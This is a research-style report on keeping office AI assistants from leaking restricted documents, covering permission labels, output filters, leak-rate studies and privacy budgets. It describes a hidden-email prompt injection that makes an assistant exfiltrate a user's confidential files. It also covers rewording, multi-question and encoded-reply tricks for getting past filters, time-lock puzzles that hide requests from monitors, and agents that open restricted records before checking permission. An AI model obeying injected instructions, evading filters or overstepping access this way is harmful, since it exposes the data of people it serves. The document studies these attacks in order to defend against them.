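Labels on passages suit most office collections, because one index can serve everyone. The search retrieves passages, so each one needs its own copy of the document's label. If software splits the relocation memo into six passages and one loses its label, the unlabeled passage may be the one that contains the date.

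Separate indexes are the easiest to understand. A search of the sales index can't return the facilities team's memo if the memo isn't in it. Separate indexes work well for a few customers who share nothing, but departments share many files. A budget that both finance and facilities may read has to be in two indexes, and the company must update or delete both copies together. Some companies duplicate the whole system, including the language models. Arceo and Narsing note that the cost then grows with the number of customers multiplied by the number of models. With 20 customers and three models, a company would run 60 model services instead of three.

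*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) puts documents, embeddings and permissions in one PostgreSQL database. A single query selects the rows that the user may read and sorts them by similarity. In a test with 50,000 documents, queries limited to one customer and certain categories took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 for a simulated system that stored the embeddings and permissions separately. The permission rule in the paper's example is an ordinary condition in the query, so a developer could leave it out of the next one, although Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget the filter in this design. PostgreSQL's row-level security avoids this problem by attaching the rule to the table, so that it applies to every query except, by default, those from the table's owner or administrators. The assistant therefore has to connect through an ordinary account.

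Filtering after retrieval is still common. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for an open-source permission system, recommends checking results after the search but before the language model receives them. The software can check each result separately, or fetch a list of everything the user may read and keep only the results on that list. Because these checks query the permission system directly, they can reflect more recent permissions than labels copied into the index the night before. An operator can get the advantages of both methods by using labels to limit the search and then checking the few results against the permission system.

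Rules that grant or deny access to a whole document are sometimes too coarse. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) discusses assistants that query company databases, where permissions can depend on the person or customer the question is about, the business area and the individual field. A manager might be allowed to read the names and job titles in a staff table but not the salaries. If the manager asks for all three, the assistant has to refuse, answer in part and explain what is missing, or ask for a narrower question.

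### When several people will see the answer

Suppose a facilities manager asks about the office move in a group chat that includes the canteen staff. The manager may read the relocation memo, so a check on the manager alone passes it, and the assistant posts the date for everyone in the chat. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, argue that an assistant should use a document only if everyone who will receive the answer may read it. For a group of people *U*, the search then covers

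{*d* in *D* : allowed(*u*, *d*) for every *u* in *U*}

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the risk with an assistant that helps Alice reply to an email from Bob. Bob hides instructions in his email that make the assistant search Alice's confidential files and encode what it finds in the draft. Alice may read the draft, notice nothing wrong and send it. If the assistant had searched only documents that both of them could read, the draft could not have contained her secrets. But Alice would then have to add any information from her confidential files herself, even when she wants Bob to have it.

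Liu applies the same rule to an assistant's memory. The software labels each remembered fact with the people who were present when it learned it. If Alice, Bob and the assistant's owner discuss a project together, the assistant can later use what they said when talking with Bob, but not what Alice told it in private. Keeping every conversation separate would also protect Alice, but the assistant then couldn't use information with Bob that he had already heard. If the software can't identify everyone present, it uses only public facts.

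These rules don't cover a model that the company has trained on its own documents, because the model can repeat their contents without a search. Bhatt and colleagues propose limiting access to such a model to people who may read every document in its training data, and Microsoft uses a version of this approach in its Copilot Tuning service. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an access rule can prevent a leak, whereas text filters can only make one less likely. This is true as long as the labels are right and the software applies the rule everywhere.

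### Why measured leak rates range from 0.2 to 100 per cent

Measured leak rates vary widely among systems that don't check permissions inside the search. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Rohith Namboothiri found in *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) that fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 per cent of basic queries. Budigi and Sirigiri tested another design that filters results afterwards. It leaked documents between customers in 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries, and moving the check into the database reduced this to zero.

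The two studies seem to count different events. Namboothiri's figure probably covers every query for which the search fetched at least one forbidden passage, even if the filter then removed it. Such queries can be common. If a user may read two thirds of a collection and the search fetches five passages at random, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. Budigi and Sirigiri counted cases in which forbidden material got past the filter because of a simulated bug, so their 0.2 per cent depends on how often the simulated filter failed.

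Both figures could describe the same system. If 86.1 per cent of queries fetched forbidden material and the filter failed on 0.2 per cent of those, forbidden material would get through in about 0.17 per cent of all queries.

Two other studies tested searches with no permission check. Arceo and Narsing found that such searches returned another customer's data in 98 to 100 per cent of test queries. In Liu's test, forbidden items reached the model's input in 82 per cent of cases.

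| Study | System without a check in the search | Event counted | Rate | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | No permission check | The search returns another customer's data | 98–100% | 0 |
| Namboothiri | Filter after retrieval | Probably that the search fetches a forbidden passage | 86.1% | not reported in the survey |
| Liu | No permission check | A forbidden item reaches the model | 82% | 0 of 200,000 |
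| Budigi and Sirigiri | Filter after retrieval, with simulated bugs | A document gets past the filter | 0.2% | 0 of 1,000 |

These rates can't be used to predict how often an ordinary office assistant would leak. Liu's test used invented conversations, many of which included similar facts about other people to make the search harder. A collection with few restricted documents would produce a much lower rate.

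Budigi and Sirigiri's result is also weak as a comparison, because 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries is only two leaks. Even with no leaks in 1,000 queries, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. The better argument for the database check is that it removes forbidden rows before any other software receives them.

Fetching a forbidden passage can do harm even if the user never receives it. The system might save it in a log or send it to an outside reranking service before the filter runs. According to Liu, Namboothiri therefore argues that the permission check should come before any component that uses a trained model.

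### Letting a model work out the permissions

Permission labels take work to maintain, so some researchers have tried to replace them with a language model's judgement. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) gave a model a written description of each user's role and had it decide whether a question and its answer suited that role. They tested it on descriptions of 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each belonging to certain kinds of character. A wizard may read about Fireball, for example, but not about the healing spell Cure Wounds. The correct decision was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

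For comparison, the researchers used a static filter that simply matched the user's role with the labels on each spell. It did better with all four language models they tried. Its F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for ARBITER. The published precision and catch rate for the best ARBITER model, Qwen2.5-14B, allow an estimate of the number of errors:

| Error | ARBITER | Static filter |
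|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions missed, of 261 | about 24 | about 5 |
| Legitimate questions blocked, of 128 | about 36 | about 32 |

The two systems blocked almost the same number of legitimate questions, but ARBITER missed about five times as many forbidden ones. The F1 scores, 0.89 and 0.93 with this model, make the difference look much smaller.

The static filter's remaining errors came mainly from the search and the language model, not from its permission rule. The search dropped some relevant documents because their similarity was below 0.5. The language model also sometimes described a forbidden spell from memory, because *Dungeons & Dragons* is a well-known game. It could reveal the date of an unannounced office move this way only if the date had been in its training data, so a static filter might miss even fewer questions about real company secrets.

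The models whose size ARBITER reports had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI agents in companies respect access rules. Once the researchers told the models what to check, the models found the relevant facts and applied the rules correctly. Without this help, they often opened a restricted record before determining that they needed permission. A permission check inside the search prevents the agent from opening the record by mistake.

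A model could still suggest a label for each new document, and the owner would confirm it before the document entered the index. A wrong label would then affect only that document, and the company could find and correct it without testing thousands of ways to ask a question.

### Missing labels and old permissions

The safety of a search over permitted documents depends on the labels that define them. Liu and colleagues tested this with four language models and a collection that included forbidden documents. With correct labels, none of the forbidden documents reached the models. When the researchers removed 12.5 per cent of the labels and let unlabelled documents through, 12.5 per cent of the forbidden documents reached the models, and the models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from 9.4 to 12.5 per cent of them.

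Treating unlabelled documents as forbidden reduced the copying to zero again. In this test, scores on ordinary questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, fell only slightly, from a range of 25–37 to 23–35 out of 100. Answers could get much worse in a company that has never labelled most of its files, because the assistant would have almost nothing to search. Such a company could start with the collections it has already labelled and add others as their owners review them.

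This rule doesn't help with wrong labels, because the software has no sign that anything is missing. In the same test, wrong labels let through 12.5 per cent of the forbidden documents. If a company with 20,000 files wrongly opens 1 per cent of them to all staff, it exposes 200 files. Employees could already open these files before the company had an assistant, but they needed to know where to look. A search by meaning can find them from a vague question, and employees can once again get past any filter on the wording of requests for these files by rewording the question.

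Permission labels can also become outdated within hours of being copied into the index. If the index copies permissions every night, someone who leaves the facilities team in the morning can still find the relocation memo that afternoon. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a much shorter delay, an average of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and its embedding, but they stored both in the same test database. A second check against the current permissions, as in OpenFGA's design, blocks most of the results that outdated labels would let through.

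Withdrawn documents cause a similar problem. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested ways to stop AI agents from using withdrawn company policies that remain in their memory. One defence excluded records marked as revoked from the search, so the agent never saw them. This works only if somebody marks the old policy as revoked when the policy changes.

### Ways around the check

Some assistants save answers to common questions. Suppose a facilities manager asks when the office is moving, and the assistant saves the reply. If another employee later asks a similar question, the assistant may return the saved answer without running a search, so the permission check never runs. Arceo and Narsing warn that saved results and conversation histories can carry information from one user to another. The simplest fix is to share saved answers only between users with the same permissions. It is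 safer to store a list of the documents behind each answer and check the new user's access to all of them, because users who have the same permissions now may not have them later.

Searches that follow links between facts can also bypass the check. Some assistants store facts as a network of people, projects and places, so a search might start from a permitted document about a supplier and follow a link to a confidential contract. The operator has to check permissions at every step, and errors in the labels can still expose documents. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which such a system remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

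Secrets can also end up in documents with different labels, as the relocation date did in the canteen minutes. For text that the assistant writes, Liu proposes that only people who may read all the sources may read a summary. A summary of the relocation memo and the canteen minutes would then be available only to the facilities team. This rule can't help when an employee types the date into the minutes, because the software has no record of where the date came from. The company could search open documents for copied passages or for the new address, but that search would have the same weaknesses as other content filters.

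An employee may work out a secret, such as a planned office move, from documents they are allowed to read. A notice might show that the lease on the current building ends in April, a job advertisement might mention an office across the river, and the parking rules might expire in March. Together these make the move fairly obvious, though none reveals it alone. People could always combine such clues, but an assistant can find them all in seconds. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict one of the documents.

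Keyword search can leak a much smaller clue through its rankings, because it usually gives more weight to rare words and may count words across the whole collection, including documents the user can't read. A hundred confidential memos containing "relocation" would make the word less rare and slightly change everyone's rankings. Liu's system doesn't prevent this leak. Preventing it would require separate word counts for each group of readers, which probably isn't worth the extra work for most offices because rankings reveal so little.

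### Rules that apply even to permitted readers

Permission checks can't enforce a ban on a subject such as the office move, because a facilities manager who is entitled to read the memo can still retrieve it. The company could remove the memo from the assistant's index, but facts about the move in other documents would remain.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows the difference between limiting readers and limiting the assistant. From January 2026, Copilot's chat tool summarised emails that users had labelled confidential. According to a Microsoft notice quoted by Windows Central, this happened even where a company had set a data-loss-prevention policy, a rule meant to keep protected content away from the assistant.

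In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the fault affected emails users had written themselves, in their Drafts and Sent Items folders. It also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see and that it had deployed a fix worldwide. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot could presumably also read incoming messages quoted in those emails, but the user would already have received these.

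If Microsoft's account is right, the permission check worked, because users received summaries only of emails they could already read. A separate rule, meant to keep confidential emails out of Copilot for every user, failed. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, describes privacy breaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft, since a company may object to an AI system processing its confidential emails even if no other person reads them. The case shows that a rule based on labels can fail even when the labels are correct, if the software doesn't apply it.

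An operator may also want to let people ask about a document, such as a licensed textbook, without giving them its full text. Mu and colleagues point out that permission rules have little control over what a model writes once it has the text. In Liu and colleagues' test, models without protection copied long passages from 64 to 89 per cent of the documents they were not supposed to quote. A permission check reduced this to between 30 and 47 per cent by removing documents that the user could not read at all. The remaining copying came from documents that the user was allowed to ask about. Such a user can also extract the contents gradually through repeated questions.

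## Filters on answers when users can ask again

A permission check can't stop staff from copying out a textbook they are allowed to ask about, so the operator also has to check the assistant's answers. Liu and colleagues tested such checks against a user who reads each answer before asking the next question. One filter stopped all copying of long passages, but the user could still recover almost half of the facts the researchers were looking for with three questions.

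### The test and its four defences

The collection held 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document. A program that never saw these questions played the user, choosing what to ask next based on the replies, refusals and deletions so far. The researchers counted how many answers to the human-written questions appeared in the assistant's replies. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the search gave it three documents at a time.

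The tests that had shown the effect of missing permission labels used the same collection. This time the researchers compared four defences:

- The permission filter removes documents that the user may not read before the model receives them.
- The similarity threshold removes any document whose cosine similarity to the question is below 0.5.
- The summary instruction tells the model to answer briefly and in its own words.
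- The eight-word guard checks the finished answer and deletes any run of eight words that also appears in a protected document.

### How the eight-word guard works

Suppose the relocation memo contains the sentence "The company will move its headquarters across the river in March." It has eleven words, and therefore four runs of eight consecutive words. If the assistant repeats it, all four runs match and the guard deletes the whole sentence.

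If the assistant writes "head office" instead of "headquarters", the filter finds no match, because "headquarters" is the sixth word and belongs to all four runs. A freer paraphrase, such as "In March, headquarters is moving to the other side of the river", shares at most two consecutive words with the memo. Either version gives the employee the same information as the original. A blocklist also compares wording rather than meaning, so it misses "what do engineers earn".

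Matching shorter runs of words would catch lightly edited copies but also delete ordinary phrases. Even eight words can be a stock phrase, such as "as soon as possible after the end of". Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) described this trade-off in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, for filters that stop models from repeating their training data. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had such a filter, which blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one that blocked every listed run of words. The models still produced near copies without any prompting from a user, because when the filter ruled out the next word, they often used a synonym or different punctuation and continued.

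The guard works as intended, provided it normalises the text first. When Liu and colleagues tested a version that skipped this step, it missed 44 of 46 copied passages from Qwen3-8B whose characters had been altered, while the normalising version caught all 46. In tests with four models, the guard deleted text from 7 to 17 per cent of ordinary answers but lowered the score of only about 5 per cent.

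### Three questions instead of one

The main results cover 120 hidden facts in 40 documents that the search found and the user was not allowed to quote. The table shows what the simulated user got from Qwen3-8B in three questions.

| Defence | Documents with a visible copy of 20 tokens or more | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 60.0% (72 of 120) |
| Eight-word guard | 0 | 48.3% (58) |
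| Guard and summary instruction | 0 | 39.2% (47) |
| Guard and permission filter | 0 | 22.5% (27) |
| All three | 0 | 27.5% (33) |

The guard stopped all copying of long passages but protected only 14 of the 72 facts that the user could get without it. The permission filter helped much more, but again only with documents the user had no right to read.

With the guard on, the user had recovered 3.3 per cent of the facts after one question, 5.0 per cent after two and 48.3 per cent after three. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because three independent tries with a 3.3 per cent chance each would recover only about 10 per cent. The third question may have worked because it built on the earlier replies, or it may have been a better question that the user could have asked first. The test doesn't separate these explanations, so a single question might reveal more than 3.3 per cent. In another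 test, apparently with one request per document, guarded answers revealed 12.4 per cent of the facts when they came from Qwen3-8B and 38.4 per cent when they came from the larger Phi-4.

In a related test without the guard, removing the document from the search results cut recovery by 43 percentage points, so most of the recovered facts came from the document. Some could have come from the model's training, since half the collection was from Wikipedia. The scoring probably missed some leaks. It counted only exact answers, and found them in only 52 per cent of the replies in which human readers saw at least some of the content.

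Those readers rated individual replies from two models, without knowing which defence was on. With Phi-4, 12 of 18 unguarded replies (66.7 per cent) revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with 7 of 18 guarded ones (38.9 per cent). With Qwen3-8B, the guard reduced the number from 6 of 18 to none, although with so few replies the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. Over three questions, Qwen3-8B revealed almost half the facts, so someone who had tested only single replies could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the guard worked.

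### The threshold and the summary instruction

Liu and colleagues tested the similarity threshold with up to seven questions on each of 80 documents that the user could ask about but not quote. They also scored from 0 to 100 how well the assistant's answers to ordinary questions covered the correct answer.

| Model | Facts recovered, no defence | Facts recovered, threshold | Change in ordinary answers |
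|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.5% | 32.5% | −11.5 points |
| Phi-4 | 40.8% | 32.1% | −13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.5% | 22.1% | −11.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 29.2% | −9.1 points |

Ordinary users got worse answers from all four models, but the facts were clearly safer with only two. The threshold cut the share of cases in which the model received the right document from 72.5 to 46.2 per cent. But it removes any weak match, so the model can miss the document when an honest employee asks a vague question and still receive it when any user asks a precise one.

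The summary instruction reduced long copying by 29 to 43 percentage points in the seven-question test, but it had almost no effect on the recovery of facts. In the planned main comparison, it changed recovery after three questions by −0.4 points with Qwen3-8B and by 0.0 with Phi-4, with a margin of error of about eight points. This is expected, because a good summary keeps the facts and changes the words.

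### What 118 papers tested

Few researchers test their defences against a user who asks again. In their survey of 118 papers, Liu and colleagues recorded how the simulated attacker could interact with each system:

| Attacker's questions | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| One | 51 |
| Several, fixed in advance | 31 |
| Several, adapted to the replies | 11 |

Of the 118 papers, 108 (92 per cent) reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported a decline. Authors nearly always tested their defences against attacks they had set up themselves, and 72 papers gave little or no indication of statistical uncertainty. Researchers are also less likely to publish a defence that failed. The 92 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often these defences would work in an office.

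Only 16 papers considered authorised users, although an employee with a login is the most likely person to probe an office assistant. The most common test collections were general question-answering sets such as Natural Questions, which contain few secrets. *SoK*, a separate review of 72 papers, also found many more proposed safeguards than mature ones.

One question isn't enough to test a filter that checks wording or meaning. Some of these papers didn't need adaptive questions, though, because rewording can't get around a permission check.

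### Permitted answers that add up

Better filters may not solve the problem, because a user can combine answers that are harmless individually. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a forbidden text *w* as a combination of parts:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Each part *e* is a permitted answer, and *S* is the way the parts fit together. If the user asks for the parts in separate conversations, a filter that checks one answer at a time never checks *w*. This works even if the assistant may give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". Four such replies are enough to identify the month of the office move, because they have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations and there are only 12 months.

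The argument assumes that the user knows *S* and which parts to ask for, which often means already knowing most of the secret. Someone who can already spell the new address gains nothing from an assistant that supplies single letters. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The assumption is easy to meet for an office secret with few possible values, such as a month or a pay band.

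Their second argument concerns reversible codes. If a user can have the model encode its replies, "The canteen opens at noon" might mean just that or stand for the date of the move. A filter that receives only the reply without the code can't distinguish the two meanings, so it must either allow every reply or block every reply. The proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. It also doesn't cover a filter that checks the question and the reply together, since the question may contain the instructions for the code.

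Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a security problem and rely more on access controls and monitoring. An operator can also restrict the assistant to replies approved in advance. This prevents unexpected answers, but makes the assistant work much like a list of frequently asked questions.

### A cryptographic limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit, which applies even to a single request. They use time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of calculations. One such puzzle asks for

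*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. A solver has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and more computers don't help. The sender knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

Ball and colleagues hide a forbidden request inside an ordinary-looking one and lock it with a puzzle that takes computing time to solve. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or distinguish the text from innocent requests.

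The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter is much weaker than the model, as many real filters are because operators want them to be fast and cheap. It also needs a model built to look for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. The proof shows only that no method of filtering requests from outside can work for every possible model. A filter might still work with the model a company actually uses, or if it is as powerful as the model or has access to the model's internal workings.

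A second theorem covers answers and holds even for filters stronger than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that an answer filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to identify. A company that knows the move is in March can check answers for that month. Recognising a hint such as "across the river" requires knowing the plan, not solving a cryptographic puzzle, so the arguments about combined answers are more relevant to an office than the cryptographic ones. None of these arguments shows how a user could get access to a document that the model never received.

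### Limiting what questions can reveal

An operator could try to limit how much all answers reveal in total. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures a leak by how much more confident a user becomes in the forbidden answer. If each reply leaks at most ε on average and the replies are independent in the sense the paper's theorem requires, *k* replies leak at most *k*ε, but dependent replies can leak more.

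The assistant can enforce the limit by giving the real answer only some of the time and otherwise returning nothing. If the worst question would leak *L*, the assistant answers with probability ε/*L*. Suppose *L* is 2 bits and the company will accept a total leak of 1 bit over ten questions. Then ε is 0.1 bits per question, and the assistant answers only 5 per cent of the questions to which it applies the rule. Honest users who ask those questions lose 95 per cent of the benefit. The loss can be much smaller when what they want to know has little to do with the secret, so an operator would have to confine the rule to sensitive subjects.

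A simple cap on the number of questions does little, since three were enough in Liu and colleagues' test and most employees need more than three a day. Some researchers instead give each document its own budget. Their method uses differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the answers would be almost as likely if any one document were missing:

P(answers with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(same answers without it)

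Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, warns that a guarantee for one answer doesn't cover a series of answers. The guarantee is measured by ε, and a smaller ε means better protection. If each answer has an ε of 10, the general guarantee for 100 answers is an ε of about 1,000, which is practically no protection.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document a privacy budget, and a document uses up part of it only when it is relevant enough to a question. Once the budget is gone, the search ignores the document. The system answered hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, whereas adding up the ε for each answer could give about 1,000.

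This worked because most documents in the standard test sets were relevant to only one or two questions. In an office, many people ask about the same document, such as the holiday calendar. According to Zhang, the published experiments allowed each document a single use, so the calendar would be unavailable after the first question. An operator could exempt such harmless documents, but somebody would have to label them. An ε of 10 is also a loose limit, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. If a secret appears in two documents, the guarantee is weaker still, with an ε of up to 20.

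Differential privacy suits questions whose answers draw on many records, such as which treatments usually help a certain kind of patient. It is a poor fit for the relocation memo because, if only one document contains the date, an answer that gives the date depends on that document, and the method is designed to prevent such dependence.

Zhang also describes systems that use the whole budget once, to make an artificial copy of the collection. Users can then ask as many questions as they like without weakening the guarantee, as long as the assistant never uses the original documents again. But the assistant can't give anyone details that are missing from the copy, or show them the original sources, which many employees would want to see when checking an answer.

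### Checking the whole conversation

A guard can compare a protected document with everything the assistant has said in a conversation, not only with its latest answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on passages that a user had collected in pieces over four answers. The guard that checked only the latest answer missed 1 of 39 passages with Qwen3-8B and 4 of 52 with Phi-4, while the guard that checked the whole conversation missed none. Both guards compare only wording, so neither would stop a user from collecting the same facts in paraphrase.

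To catch a secret spread across several permitted answers, a model would have to judge what those answers reveal together. An office assistant has an advantage over a public chatbot because employees log in and the operator can link one person's conversations, though two colleagues can still compare their answers.

False alarms also do more harm when a filter watches whole conversations. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless questions, and the assistant ends the conversation after the first flag. If the errors are independent, someone who asks 20 harmless questions has an 18 per cent chance of being cut off (1 − 0.99²⁰). Having a person review flagged conversations instead would be gentler, but the reviewer would then be reading employees' questions.

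### Withholding the document

If the model never receives the relocation memo, users can't extract the memo's text from it, however many questions they ask. But the assistant also can't use the memo for harmless purposes, such as telling staff when to pack their desks. This loss is usually small when the secret is a few short facts, but withholding a licensed textbook from the model removes the reason for having the book in the collection.

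The company can reduce the loss by writing a separate note with only the facts that staff may know, and having the assistant search that instead. An employee who asks ten questions can then learn only what is in the note. Somebody has to write the note and keep it up to date, and the assistant can't answer questions that the note's author didn't foresee.
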